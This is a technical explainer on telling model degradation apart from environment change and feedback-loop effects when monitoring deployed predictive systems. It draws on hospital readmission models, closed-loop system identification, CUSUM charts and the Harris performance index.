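# Monitoring deployed AI whose outputs shape its inputs: telling degradation from environment change

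## How a deployed model comes to shape its own inputs

Monitoring a deployed AI model means measuring, after its release, how well it still does its job. Developers test models before release, but mostly under controlled conditions, which leave out what people do with the outputs. Once a model is in use, doctors treat the patients it flags and lenders turn away the applicants it marks down. These responses change both the data the model later receives and the outcomes by which its owners judge it. A drop in measured accuracy is then hard to interpret, because it can come from a fault in the model, a change in the world, or people's response to the model's outputs. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field for NIST, the US standards agency, lists detecting drift (a change over time in a model's data or performance) among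 the barriers to monitoring, and feedback between people and AI systems among the subjects that have received too little research.

### One hospital model, three explanations

American hospitals lose money when too many patients come back within thirty days of discharge, so many of them use a model to pick out the patients who need help after going home. *Implementation and Continuous Monitoring* (Gallagher, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) describes one such model at the three hospitals of Duke University's health system in North Carolina. Every four hours it computes a risk score from 0 to 100 for each inpatient, using age, diagnoses, laboratory results, medicines and earlier use of care. The hospitals set the threshold for "high risk" to include the top quarter of patients, because staff estimated that they could arrange extra help for about that many. The help included a doctor's appointment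 within seven days, a phone call within 48 hours and a pharmacist's review of the patient's medicines. Such schemes can be large. *Evaluation of an intervention targeted with predictive analytics to prevent readmissions* reports that 80,424 patients at 21 Kaiser Permanente hospitals in California had a medium or high predicted risk and were therefore due for follow-up care.

Duke's measures of accuracy included positive predictive value and AUC. The positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who came back, ranged from 0.217 to 0.248, when 10 to 12 per cent of all patients came back. The AUC, the probability that the model ranks a patient who returned above one who did not, ranged from 0.716 to 0.760, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Both measures were calculated from outcomes after staff had tried to keep some of the flagged patients from returning.

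Suppose a hospital first runs its readmission model silently, with nobody acting on the scores. The model flags 1,000 patients and 250 of them are readmitted, a positive predictive value of 0.25. A year after staff start using the scores, the model again flags 1,000 patients, but only 200 are readmitted, so the value has dropped to 0.20. Any of three causes could have produced the same 200 recorded readmissions. A software update may have cut off the laboratory results, so that the model now flags many patients who were never at much risk. A new clinic nearby may have reduced readmissions by a fifth among all patients, flagged or not. Or the staff's phone calls and early appointments may have prevented 50 readmissions.

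The lost laboratory results are an example of degradation, which means that the monitored system itself has got worse, whether in the model, its software or the mechanism that corrects it. The new clinic is an environment change, which would have happened whatever the system had done. The successful appointments are a loop-induced change, which the system's earlier outputs caused. More than one of these can occur in the same quarter.

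These causes call for different responses. If laboratory results are being lost, the hospital should fix that. If the new clinic explains the drop, the hospital should re-estimate its patients' risks. If the appointments explain it, nothing needs fixing, and retraining on the new records could do harm because it would lower the scores of the patients whom the appointments protect. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) demonstrated this last effect by editing the data given to a published model that runs on health records, while leaving the model unchanged. The edits changed flagged, untreated patients to treated ones with some probability, and treatment then prevented a bad outcome with some probability. As both probabilities approached one, the AUC fell markedly, although the model's true ability to predict had not changed. The simulation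 shows that a model's measured performance can fall because the model helps patients, but it does not show how often this happens in real hospitals.

Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, call change caused by the feedback loop "performative drift" and change from other sources "intrinsic drift", and they point out that standard drift detectors cannot distinguish the two. More generally, Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, note that changes with quite different causes can look the same in the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes, which is all that most definitions of drift refer to. Different causes did leave different patterns in their simulated data, so the data can sometimes give a clue to the cause, but they had built those data themselves and knew which mechanism they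 had altered.

### Open and closed loops

In control engineering, a system is open-loop if its outputs do not affect its later inputs, and closed-loop if they do. A boiler on a timer is open-loop because it burns for its set hours however warm the house is. A car's cruise control is closed-loop because it opens the throttle when a hill slows the car below the speed the driver chose, which changes the next speed it measures.

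The cruise control is the controller, which observes an error and acts to reduce it. The effect of the hill is the disturbance, the part of the measured output that the controller's actions don't cause. The delay is the number of time steps before an action can affect the measured output.

For a deployed AI, the controller is the model and its correction mechanism. At Duke, the mechanism was a working group of doctors, case managers, statisticians and others who checked the model's performance every quarter and could reset its thresholds. A bad flu season would be a disturbance. If a hospital reports thirty-day readmissions for each day's discharges, the complete figures cannot reflect a new threshold until thirty days after the first affected patients go home, a delay of thirty daily steps. Feedback also reaches the model through its inputs, which include each patient's earlier use of care.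 If staff prevent a readmission this month, that can lower the same patient's score at the next stay.

The analogy is imperfect. Cruise control steadies the same quantity that the driver reads off the dial, whereas a hospital's loop reduces readmissions while the people monitoring the model track its accuracy. Reducing readmissions can lower that accuracy.

### Where feedback enters

Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, traced the stages of a decision process to find where a decision can feed back. A person comes from some population and has an underlying trait, such as the ability to repay a loan. Measured features stand in for that trait. The model uses them to make a prediction, and somebody then makes a decision. An outcome follows, and the case may join the data for the next round of training. The decision can feed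 back into every stage except the prediction itself, which gives five types of loop. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, adopt this classification in a review of 84 works on performative prediction, the study of predictions that change what they predict.

In a sampling loop, a model's outputs affect which cases reach it. If speech recognition works badly for non-native speakers, they stop using it, and the product then receives recordings mostly from native speakers. Its average accuracy may even rise. Pagan and colleagues simulated a recommender with 1,000 users in two groups. Users who received no recommendation left, and new users tended to resemble those who remained. The less interested group shrank from 504 users to 89.

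In an outcome loop, the decision alters the outcome before anyone records it. For example, a lender who charges a risky applicant more interest makes default more likely. Pagan and colleagues count this as a loop only where the outcome comes back into use, for instance in training or validation data, and a monitoring report is one such use. An outcome loop can make a prediction fail or come true. Fybish and Susnjak call the readmission model self-negating because the follow-up care prevents what the model predicted. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) give a hypothetical example of the opposite, a self-fulfilling loop, in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*. A model puts a transplant patient's chance of survival at 9 per cent, but the hospital reserves its artificial lung for patients above 10 per cent, so the patient goes without and dies. Retrained on such records,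 the model predicts 0 per cent for the next such patient, and its accuracy looks excellent throughout. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* analyses this case formally and finds that a model can keep its measured performance after deployment and still cause harm, while a loss of discrimination (the ability to rank patients by risk) may be a sign of benefit.

People also adapt to a model's outputs. If a news recommender shifts its readers' opinions, the trait being measured has changed, and Pagan and colleagues call this an individual loop. In a feature loop, only the measurement changes, as when repaying a loan raises the borrower's credit score. People can cause either loop deliberately. Students who know a college's admission rule may study harder, which changes their preparation, or may train for the entrance test alone, which changes only their score.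 Fybish and Susnjak list these strategic reactions as a separate type and give the hypothetical example of a patient who exaggerates symptoms to get follow-up care. In the original classification, they are special cases of individual and feature loops. That seems better, because a person's motive does not change where the feedback enters.

In the last type, the ML model loop, the model's decisions affect which data it is later trained on. A lender sees repayment only on the loans it grants, and a police force records crime mainly where it patrols. Retraining alone does not close the loop if every case enters the training data regardless of the decision. Pagan and colleagues call this an open loop with memory.

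Several types of loop usually occur together, and lending can show all five at once. The loops are not always harmful. In one of the recommender simulations, the feature loop gradually corrected an initial underestimate of one group's interests. The existence of a loop therefore doesn't by itself indicate whether measured performance will rise or fall.

### Validation, monitoring and the control chart

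Validation gives a single estimate of how well a model performs on a given body of data, and that estimate becomes outdated. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* argues that every prediction model has an expiry date, usually unstated, because populations and treatments change, and that putting a model into practice may itself invalidate its predictions.

*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) treats monitoring as a way to limit how long people are exposed to a faulty model, rather than as repeated validation. Speed then matters much more than it does in validation. So does a low rate of false alarms, since each alarm sends a quality team looking for a cause. These two aims conflict because a more sensitive monitor catches faults sooner but also reacts more often to chance.

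The usual instrument is the control chart, which Walter Shewhart invented at Bell Labs in the 1920s for manufacturing. It plots a statistic over time beside a limit, and a point beyond the limit raises an alarm. Shewhart's version judges each point alone, which suits large, sudden faults. The CUSUM chart, short for cumulative sum and published by E. S. Page in 1954, adds up small deviations. For a measure that ought not to fall, the running total is

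C(t) = max(0, C(t−1) + T − x(t) − k)

where x(t) is the latest value, T the target and k a small allowance for ordinary variation. Suppose the target is a positive predictive value of 0.25 and the allowance 0.01. A week at 0.27 would push the total below zero, so it stays at zero. A week at 0.22 adds 0.02. With the limit at 0.09, five such weeks in a row raise an alarm, whereas a Shewhart chart with its limit at 0.20 would stay quiet for as long as the value held at 0.22. Engineers rate such a chart by its average run length, which JMP's *CUSUM Control Charts*, a software manual, defines as the average number of observations before a signal. It should be long while all is well and short after a fault.

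The formula gives the same result whatever made x(t) fall. Follow-up appointments that prevent readmissions raise the total just as lost laboratory results do. In a simulation of the readmission model by Feng and colleagues, a chart that ignored this was erratic. A chart that shows little change is also ambiguous. Duke's AUC varied by less than 7 per cent over two years, which Gallagher and colleagues took as a sign of sound performance. They may well have been right, but a slow decline in the model and a change among the patients could also have offset each other.

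### What each kind of evidence can answer

To get from "something changed" to a cause takes information from outside the chart, and the available kinds of evidence answer different questions.

| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Under what assumptions can anyone separate the causes? | Whether a given deployment meets them |
| Industrial records | Have diagnostic tools, such as the Harris index of control performance, found real faults in working plants? | Whether they would do so for AI systems |
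| Simulation | Does a method recover a cause that the researchers planted? | How common that cause is |
| Randomised trials | What difference do the model's outputs make? | Which component is at fault if the difference shrinks |
| Repeated fixed tests | Did the system's answers change while the inputs stayed the same? | Whether users' own inputs and outcomes changed too |
| Closed-loop experiments | What happens when outputs return as inputs under known conditions? | Whether deployed systems run under such conditions |
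| Records from deployed systems | What happened, and when? | Why, unless something varied independently of the loop |

Hospitals have tried or considered several of these, and Ansari and colleagues describe the obstacles. Withholding the scores for randomly chosen patients gives a sound estimate of accuracy, but is hard to defend ethically once the tool is part of standard care. Tracking patients' health shows whether care has improved, but a lack of improvement may mean that clinicians distrust the model or have no effective treatment to offer, and an improvement may be seasonal. Statistical adjustment for treatment needs neither randomisation nor withheld scores, but it assumes that treated and untreated patients do not differ in any important way missing from the records, which cannot be tested using those records.

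## Why data recorded inside a feedback loop mislead

Whoever monitors a deployed system usually has only routine records of what the system did and what happened afterwards. An analyst can estimate an action's effect from these records fairly easily if the action was unrelated to the other influences on the outcome. In a closed loop, however, the system acts in response to those influences, so its actions are correlated with them and the estimate is biased. Collecting more records of the same kind does not remove this feedback-induced bias.

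Control engineers met this problem in system identification, the practice of estimating a model of a machine or plant from its recorded inputs and outputs. Factories often cannot switch off a controller for an experiment without risking safety or production, and nobody can remove the feedback in an economy or a living body. Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström surveyed the fast-growing literature in *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop* (1976, published in *Automatica* in 1977). They noted some confusion about whether identification could succeed under feedback, since several common methods did not.

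### A car on a hilly road

Cruise control is enough to show the bias. Let y be the car's speed and u its throttle opening, both measured as deviations from their averages. Suppose that each record covers a minute, long enough for the car and the controller to settle. Then

y = Gu + v

u = r − Fy

Here G is the effect of one unit of throttle on speed, and v is the disturbance, in this case the hills. F is the strength of the controller's reaction to speed. The last term, r, is the part of the throttle setting that comes from outside the loop, for instance when the driver chooses a new speed. Assume that r and v are independent. Substituting each equation into the other gives

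y = (Gr + v) / (1 + GF)

u = (r − Fv) / (1 + GF)

The second line shows the difficulty, because the throttle contains the term −Fv. A hill that slows the car also opens the throttle. An analyst who wants to know G might regress y on u, which means fitting a straight line through the recorded pairs. The slope of that line is the covariance of y and u divided by the variance of u:

slope = (G·var r − F·var v) / (var r + F²·var v)

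On a flat road var v is zero and the slope equals G, as it should. If the driver never changes the set speed, var r is zero and the slope is −1/F. This is the controller's rule, u = −Fy, rearranged as y = −u/F, so it doesn't depend on the engine. Gustavsson and colleagues gave this result for two standard techniques, correlation analysis and spectral analysis, and credited it to earlier authors, including the statistician Hirotugu Akaike.

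Take G = 0.5, F = 1 and var v = 1. With r at zero, an uphill stretch of v = −3 produces a throttle of +2 and a speed of −2. A downhill stretch of +3 produces −2 and +2. The line through those two points has a slope of −1, so opening the throttle seems to slow the car. Outside variation moves the slope towards the truth, but slowly:

| Variance of r | Slope of y on u | cov(y, r) / cov(u, r) |
|---|---|---|
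| 0 | −1 | undefined |
| 1 | −0.25 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 0.35 | 0.5 |

The ratio in the last column gives the correct value, G, whenever r varies. The hills drop out of both covariances because r is independent of them, which leaves G·var r/(1 + GF) in the numerator and var r/(1 + GF) in the denominator.

The slope is also a poor instrument for noticing change. Suppose a mechanic tracks it to detect engine wear, with var r at 9. If the driver moves to a hillier district and var v rises from 1 to 9, the slope falls from 0.35 to −0.25, although the engine is exactly as good as before. A new controller setting would move it too. In a hospital that makes more follow-up calls whenever readmissions rise, the signs are reversed. Weeks with many calls are then weeks with many readmissions, and a regression suggests that the calls send patients back. (The bias in the predictive value of a readmission score,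 which successful appointments lower, is a related problem.)

Real systems respond over time, so engineers repeat the calculation at each frequency. They use spectra, which show how a signal's variance is divided between slow and fast movements. Enqvist's Linköping University lecture *Modeling and Learning for Dynamical Systems* gives the corresponding limit for the standard spectral estimate. The slide has a minus sign in the denominator where the formula above has a plus, but this must be a misprint, because the lecture's own expression for the input's spectrum adds the two parts.

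### The direct method and the memory of disturbances

A delay removes part of the problem. If the throttle affects speed only in the next period, it cannot have responded to a shock that arrives in that period. But it did respond to earlier hills, and a hill usually lasts more than one period. Suppose that

y(t) = 0.5u(t−1) + v(t)

u(t) = −y(t)

and that each disturbance is 0.8 times the previous one plus a fresh shock. Regressing speed on the previous period's throttle then gives −0.5, which is the right size with the wrong sign. If the disturbances had no memory, the same regression would give the correct 0.5.

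The direct method is meant to handle this memory. The analyst uses only the records of u and y, ignores the feedback, and jointly fits G, the effect of the action, and H, a noise model that describes how fresh shocks build up into the disturbance v. The fitting procedure, called the prediction-error method, picks the pair that best predicts each output from the past. If H is right, it predicts the part of the present hill carried over from earlier periods, leaving only the fresh shock, which can't be correlated with any earlier action.

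Enqvist gives the size of the error that a wrong noise model causes. At each frequency, the bias B in the estimate of G satisfies

|B|² = (λ / Φ) · (Φₑ / Φ) · |H₀ − H|²

where λ is the variance of the fresh shocks, Φ is the spectrum of the input, Φₑ is the part of that spectrum that comes from feedback of the disturbance, H₀ is the true noise model and H the fitted one. Since the three factors multiply, the bias is small if the input is large compared with the shocks, if little of the input comes from feedback, or if the noise model is accurate. Ljung and Forssell (1999), in *An alternative motivation for the indirect approach to closed-loop identification*, studied the same error and showed how to choose the form of the noise model so as to avoid it.

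An estimate is consistent if it converges to the true value as records accumulate. For the direct method, this requires a stable loop with a delay somewhere in it, records informative enough to single out one model, and a family of models flexible enough to describe both the true G and the true H. The need to describe H is specific to closed loops; in an open loop, a crude noise model still allows a consistent estimate of G. Enqvist shows the effect of the noise model with 10,000 simulated samples from a closed loop whose disturbance was correlated over time. A model that treated the disturbance as unrelated shocks gave a wrong estimate of G, even though its form for the process was correct. A model with the correct noise structure was accurate. A long regression on 50 past outputs and 100 past inputs, which can approximate any linear system and its noise, was also roughly accurate.

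The direct method has large practical advantages because it requires no knowledge of the controller, which may be complicated, and no record of r. For a deployed AI, though, the condition on the noise model is hard to meet. A hospital would have to describe how flu, staffing and the mix of patients carry over from one week to the next. Treating each week's deviation as independent amounts to choosing the crudest noise model, one that ignores this carry-over.

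### Methods that use a signal from outside the loop

In the indirect method, the analyst first estimates the effect of r on y, which is an open-loop problem because r does not respond to anything in the loop. In the car example that effect is G/(1 + GF), or one third. Knowing that F = 1, the analyst can solve for G and get 0.5. This method does not require an accurate noise model, but it does require a record of r and exact knowledge of the controller. An analyst who wrongly believed that F was 2 would get G = 1, twice the true value. Even a known controller can depart from its formula, as when the throttle reaches its stop. When the controller includes people, such as clinicians deciding how to act on a risk score, there may be no formula.

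The joint input-output method avoids this requirement by treating both u and y as outputs driven by r and the noise. In the example, one unit of r raises speed by one third and throttle by two thirds, so the ratio is 0.5, as shown in the last column of the table. Economists would call r an instrumental variable. The two-stage method is a variant that first estimates the part of the throttle that r explains, then regresses speed on that part alone. Both versions fail if r doesn't come from outside the loop. If the driver chooses a lower speed on steep roads, for example, r depends on the hills, and the hills bias the estimate. Both versions also tend to be less precise than a direct method with a correct noise model, and the ratio becomes very unstable when r has little effect on u.

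Sometimes nobody knows the feedback rule, and nobody can record r or add a test signal. Anderson and Gevers (1982) analysed this case in *Identifiability of Linear Stochastic Systems Operating Under Linear Feedback*, giving a human operator as an example of such feedback. A form of the joint method can still work there, because the operator's small departures from any fixed rule act as an unrecorded outside signal. The analyst models u and y together as driven by two noise sources, then works out which path each source took. This requires the operator's underlying rule to be linear and constant over time, and some prior knowledge of where the delays lie and how the operator's departures relate to the disturbance. The direct method allows the rule to change over time, but the analyst must choose the form of the model in advance. The joint method is therefore less suitable when clinicians gradually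 learn to trust or ignore a score, because their rule is changing.

Forssell and Ljung (1999), in *Closed-loop identification revisited*, placed these approaches in one framework and showed that most of them are prediction-error methods that differ in how they represent the process and the noise. Choosing between them is therefore largely a matter of deciding whether to rely on a good noise model, a known controller, or a signal that is independent of the disturbance.

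### Why excitation matters

Bias is not the only trouble that feedback causes. The records may also contain too little information to single out one model, whatever the method. Suppose that speed follows

y(t) = a·y(t−1) + b·u(t−1) + e(t)

where e(t) is a fresh shock, and that the controller sets u(t) = −F·y(t). Since the throttle is always the same multiple of speed, the records obey

y(t) = (a − bF)·y(t−1) + e(t)

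and reveal only the combination a − bF. With a = 0.9, b = 0.5 and F = 0.4, that combination is 0.7. But a = 0.7 with b = 0 gives 0.7 as well, and so does a = 1.3 with b = 1.5. The records fit a car whose throttle works and a car whose throttle is disconnected equally well. Gustavsson and colleagues, whose example this is in slightly different notation, pointed out that knowing F does not help.

Excitation helps. It is variation in a system's actions that comes from outside the loop, such as deliberate randomisation. Gustavsson and colleagues proved that if each of a system's inputs has its own sufficiently varied outside signal, the direct method can identify the system under any linear feedback, provided the loop contains a delay. Switching between controllers can serve the same purpose. If F changes from 0.4 to 0.8 in the example, the combination will fall to 0.5 if the throttle works and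 stay at 0.7 if it is disconnected. For a system with one input and one output, two suitably different controllers are enough. A hospital that changes the threshold of its risk score therefore creates useful evidence, as long as the patients and the effect of the care stay the same across the change.

Excitation disturbs the operation the controller is there to protect. Sobolic, Aljanaideh and Bernstein (2018), in *A numerical investigation of direct and indirect closed-loop architectures*, describe adding a test signal as trading performance for accuracy. But Söderström, Ljung and Gustavsson (1975), in *On the Accuracy Problem in Identification*, found that when the output's variance is limited, an experiment with feedback can be more accurate than one without it (an open-loop test). The 1976 survey worked this out for a simple system. The best experiments either combined feedback with added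 random variation or spent half the time on each of two controllers, and except in a special case no open-loop test did as well. When the limit applied to the size of the actions instead, an open-loop test could do equally well. The survey's rule of thumb is to use feedback to steady the output as much as possible, then add random variation until the output reaches its permitted variance.

Gustavsson and colleagues found support for this in two experiments on a loaded 255,000-ton tanker in the Indian Ocean. One lasted 78 minutes without feedback, and the other lasted 59 minutes with an autopilot and added rudder movements. The autopilot reduced the variance of the ship's heading to about a quarter of its value without feedback, yet the two estimates of how the ship responded to its rudder were about equally accurate. They also experimented with a ball on a tilting bar. The ball rolls off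 unless something controls the bar, so they left the controller running and varied the target position. They recovered the ball's known physics over a wide range of frequencies from twenty seconds of data. Randomising a small share of a deployed model's outputs would add this kind of deliberate variation while the system keeps running.

### When routine records are informative anyway

In the throttle example, the records were useless because the action was always the same multiple of the latest output. Anything that breaks this proportion helps. Suppose the throttle takes two periods to act instead of one. The records then obey

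y(t) = a·y(t−1) − bF·y(t−2) + e(t)

and the two unknowns affect different past values, so a regression can separate them. A disconnected throttle would leave no trace of y(t−2). The analyst has to know the delay for this to work. A more complex controller has a similar effect. If it responds to the last two speeds rather than only the latest, the older speed again enters the equation only through b.

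Söderström, Gustavsson and Ljung (1975), in *Identifiability conditions for linear systems operating in closed loop*, derived necessary and sufficient conditions for identifying a system run by a fixed, noise-free linear controller with no outside signal. Gevers, Bazanella and colleagues, in *Identification and the information matrix*, later worked out how much outside signal, or excitation, makes up for a controller that is too simple. They call data informative if no two different models in the chosen family make the same predictions on them. In one common family, the model predicts from a fixed number of past outputs and a fixed number of past actions. Routine records are then informative without excitation exactly when the controller uses at least as many past outputs as the model does, or at least as many past actions. If the controller uses fewer of both, the excitation required equals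 the smaller of the two shortfalls, on a scale where a constant non-zero target counts as one and a single sine wave as two.

Gevers and colleagues checked this with 100,000 simulated samples of one process under two controllers. The more complex controller needed no excitation, while the simpler one needed a constant target. When they fitted a larger model than the process required, the constant target was no longer enough, but a sine wave was. The amount of excitation needed therefore depends on the model the analyst fits. If a monitoring team adds terms to its model as a precaution, its records may no longer be informative enough to fit it.

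Nonlinear controllers usually help as well. Once a throttle reaches its stop, it stays there while the car keeps slowing, so action and output no longer move in proportion. Lu, Gopaluni and colleagues used this in *Model-Plant Mismatch Detection with Support Vector Machines* to detect outdated controller models from routine records. Their industrial controllers keep quantities such as temperature and flow within limits, and become nonlinear when those limits restrict what the controller can do. A readmission score with a cut-off is similarly nonlinear, because follow-up starts at the threshold instead of growing steadily with the risk. This gives some reason to hope that hospital records are more informative than the throttle example suggests, though the exact results of Gevers and colleagues cover only linear systems.

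Informative records can still give imprecise answers. Lu and colleagues used routine data to obtain estimates that converge to the truth, but the variance was so high that they could not treat a difference between an estimate and the controller's model as proof of a fault. An analyst also cannot always find out afterwards whether the records were informative. Gustavsson and colleagues showed that, with a fixed linear controller and no outside signal, many different processes would have produced exactly the same inputs and outputs. Only prior knowledge of how complex the process is, such as how many past values affect it, can rule the others out.

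## Benchmark indices computed from routine records

Engineers can use routine records to estimate how much of the output's variation a better controller would have removed, even when, as is often the case, the records contain too little information to estimate how strongly the controller's actions affect the output. The Harris index measures how much variation could have been removed. It is a benchmark index, a number that compares current performance with a stated reference. Its reference is the minimum variance, the smallest output variance that any linear feedback controller could achieve given the delay and the disturbance. Harris (1989), in *Assessment of control loop performance*, showed that an engineer can estimate this minimum by fitting a time-series model to the output alone, recorded under ordinary control, and demonstrated the method on data from a pilot plant and from production.

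### A moderation service with a two-day delay

A hypothetical service removes posts whose harmfulness score exceeds a threshold. Reviewers check a sample each day, and y(t) is the number of wrong removals per thousand posts on day t, minus a target. The target is above zero because a threshold high enough to spare every harmless post would let too many harmful ones through. The disturbance D(t) is the value y(t) would take if the threshold stayed at its usual setting. It rises, for instance, when a news event brings in many angry but harmless posts.

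Every evening the service chooses a new setting. Staff test it the next day and release it the day after, so Monday's choice first affects Wednesday's posts. Let u(t) be the effect of that choice on wrong removals. Then

y(t) = D(t) + u(t−2)

D(t) = 0.8D(t−1) + a(t)

u(t) = −0.64g·D(t)

Here a(t) is a new, unpredictable shock with variance σa². The service can calculate D(t) by subtracting the effect of its earlier choice from the day's error. Since the disturbance keeps 0.8 of its size from one day to the next, the best forecast of it two days ahead is 0.64D(t). The service cancels a share g of this forecast, where g is 0.8 in a healthy service and 0 if the correction mechanism fails.

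### From minimum variance to the Harris index

Applying the second equation twice gives D(t) = a(t) + 0.8a(t−1) + 0.64D(t−2), so

y(t) = a(t) + 0.8a(t−1) + 0.64(1 − g)D(t−2)

The first two terms come from shocks that arrived after the service chose the current setting, so no choice of g can remove them. The last term disappears if g = 1. It is uncorrelated with the others, so the variances add, and the lowest possible total variance is (1 + 0.8²)σa², or 1.64σa².

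Cancelling the forecast is the minimum variance strategy, which Karl Johan Åström of Lund worked out for general linear systems. Åström (1967), in *Computer Control of a Paper Machine*, reported trials of such methods on a working machine. Åström (1975), in *Stochastic Control Theory and Some of Its Industrial Applications*, explained why a manufacturer would minimise variance. If a customer rejects batches in which too much of the product exceeds a limit, a factory with a steadier product can set its average closer to the limit and save raw material or energy. He also listed applications to indoor climate, supertanker autopilots and a pilot distillation column, and wrote that models from plant experiments had predicted the controllers' performance very accurately. But the experiments took a lot of time and skilled staff. Harris's method doesn't need these experiments if the aim is only to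 find out how far an existing controller is from the optimum.

For the general case, write the output of a stable linear loop as a weighted sum of past shocks:

y(t) = a(t) + ψ1·a(t−1) + ψ2·a(t−2) + …

The numbers 1, ψ1, ψ2 and so on are the closed-loop impulse weights. Each gives the share of a single shock that is still present in the output so many periods later. In the healthy service they are 1, 0.8, 0.128, 0.102 and so on, and without correction they are 1, 0.8, 0.64, 0.512. If the delay is b periods, the minimum variance is

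σmv² = (1 + ψ1² + … + ψ(b−1)²)σa²

and the Harris index, in the form that Harris and Seppala, in *Recent Developments in Controller Performance Monitoring and Assessment Techniques*, call the normalised performance index, is

η = 1 − σmv²/σy²

where σy² is the actual variance of the output. An η of 0 means that no linear feedback controller could do better, and an η near 1 means that a better one could in principle remove nearly all the variation.

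The formula takes its weights from the loop as it runs, with whatever controller is installed. This is valid because feedback cannot alter the first b weights, which is called the invariance property. Any action that affects today's output dates from at least b periods ago, and the feedback controller chose it from outputs recorded up to that time, which contain only shocks that had already arrived. The action can therefore change the weights on shocks that are b or more periods old, but not on newer ones. Dumont, Kammer and colleagues (2002), in *Control System Performance Monitoring*, prove this by dividing the disturbance's polynomial into a part that covers the delay and a remainder, and showing that the controller appears only in the remainder.

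The same argument applies to people who react to the system. Suppose some users reword their posts whenever the threshold tightens. This loop-induced change also begins no earlier than two days after the service's decision, so it does not affect the first two weights as long as it is linear, but it does change the later ones. A rise in η can therefore come from a failing correction mechanism or from users who have learned to evade one that works.

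The index also avoids the identification problem of closed-loop data. If several processes fit the same records equally well, they all give the same weights, so the analyst never has to choose between them. However, η shows how much variance a better controller could remove, but not what to change.

### Four events in the moderation service

Raw variance would mislead anyone monitoring this service, as four cases show.

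| Event | σy² | σmv² | η |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy service (g = 0.8, σa² = 1) | 1.69 | 1.64 | 0.03 |
| Correction stops (g = 0) | 2.78 | 1.64 | 0.41 |
| Shocks grow (σa² = 1.65) | 2.78 | 2.71 | 0.03 |
| Disturbance lasts longer (0.95 instead of 0.8), same correction | 3.47 | 1.90 | 0.45 |

When the correction stops, the variance rises by about two thirds. It rises by the same amount when the service keeps working but the shocks grow, perhaps because an election campaign makes the daily mix of posts more erratic. A chart of the variance cannot distinguish this environment change from degradation. The index can, because larger shocks raise the actual and the minimum variance in the same proportion. The operators can then conclude from an η of 0.03 that adjusting the correction rule won't help. If a variance of 2.78 is still too high, Harris and Seppala advise changing the process, either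 by shortening the delay or making the disturbance milder at its source.

In the last row the service still applies −0.512D(t), but disputes among its users now last longer. The best forecast two days ahead has become 0.9025D(t), so the old correction is too small. The index rises to 0.45, slightly higher than when the mechanism fails outright. It correctly shows that the controller could do better, since retuning would reduce the variance from 3.47 to 1.90. But nothing in the service has broken, and an operator who took η as a measure of degradation would look for a fault that does not exist. The index measures how well the controller suits the present disturbance, so a change in either can raise it.

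Thornhill, Huang and Shah (2003), in *Controller Performance Assessment in Set Point Tracking and Regulatory Control*, produced this effect in a real tank of water. They kept the level controller's settings fixed and changed only the disturbance. η was 0.15 when compressed air bubbled through the tank, an essentially random disturbance, and 0.97 when the cold-water flow oscillated regularly. In simulations that mixed the two disturbances in different proportions, again with one controller, η ranged from 0.07 to 0.998. (The paper uses a reversed index, σmv²/σy², for which 1 is best; its figures are converted to η here.)

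They proposed a simple check of whether the error is random, which is the correlation between the error and its latest change. The correlation is about 0.71 if the error is pure noise and close to 0 if it is a slow oscillation. The check works for that purpose, but it would not help the moderation service, where the correlation is nearly the same if the correction stops (0.32) as if the disturbance lasts longer (0.31).

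The early weights are more useful. If the correction stops, ψ1 stays at 0.8, whereas a longer-lasting disturbance raises it to 0.95, a change that linear feedback could not have caused. But with only a hundred days of records, a long autoregression (a model that predicts each value from many earlier ones) estimates ψ1 with a standard error of about 0.1, so a change of 0.15 could easily be chance. If the delay is a single period, ψ1 can't be used to tell the two cases apart, because the only weight that linear feedback cannot change is the 1 on the newest shock.

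### Estimating the index

Lahti's master's thesis on marine engines, *Performance Index for Closed-Loop Controls* (2018), describes several ways to do the calculation. The standard method has four steps.

1. Take a stretch of records during which the target, the controller and the process stayed the same.
2. Fit a time-series model to the output, and take the variance of its one-step errors as σa².
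3. Work out the impulse weights from the fitted model.
4. Add the squares of the first b weights, counting the initial 1, multiply by σa², and compare the result with the variance of the output.

For the healthy moderation service, the second step would give approximately

y(t) = 0.8y(t−1) + a(t) − 0.512a(t−2)

The weights are this equation's daily outputs after a single shock of 1. The output is 1 on the first day, 0.8 on the second, and 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.512 = 0.128 on the third. After that it shrinks by a fifth each day. Only the first two weights affect the minimum variance.

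Desborough and Harris's shortcut gives η without the weights. The analyst regresses the output on its own values from b or more periods earlier. A controller could have cancelled in time whatever this regression can predict, so η is the share of variance the regression explains. For example, without correction, the best forecast of today's error is 0.64 times the error two days ago. This forecast explains 0.64² of the variance, which is the 0.41 in the table.

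Lahti also describes a recursive version for continuous monitoring, which gradually gives older records less weight. Another method, called filtering and correlation analysis, recovers the shocks from the output, then sums the squared correlations between the output and the shocks of the last b periods. In the healthy service, the two squared correlations are 0.59 and 0.38, and their sum, 0.97, is 1 − η.

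A still simpler test of whether a controller has reached the minimum is to check the correlation between errors b or more periods apart. Under minimum variance control, these errors are uncorrelated because they share no shocks. Harris and Seppala note that the converse also holds for any stable controller. In the moderation service, the correlation between errors two days apart would be 0 at the optimum. It is 0.14 in the healthy service and 0.64 without correction. In a hundred days of records, chance alone can produce a correlation of 0.2 or slightly more, so the test would detect the stopped correction but often miss the small difference between the healthy service and the optimum. When the disturbance lasts longer, the correlation is 0.62, so the test, like the index, can't distinguish this change from stopped correction.

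A constant error does not change the variance. If the healthy service averaged one wrong removal per thousand above its target, its variance would still be 1.69. Harris and Seppala therefore recommend using the mean squared error in place of σy². In this example, that replaces 1.69 with 2.69 and raises η from 0.03 to 0.39.

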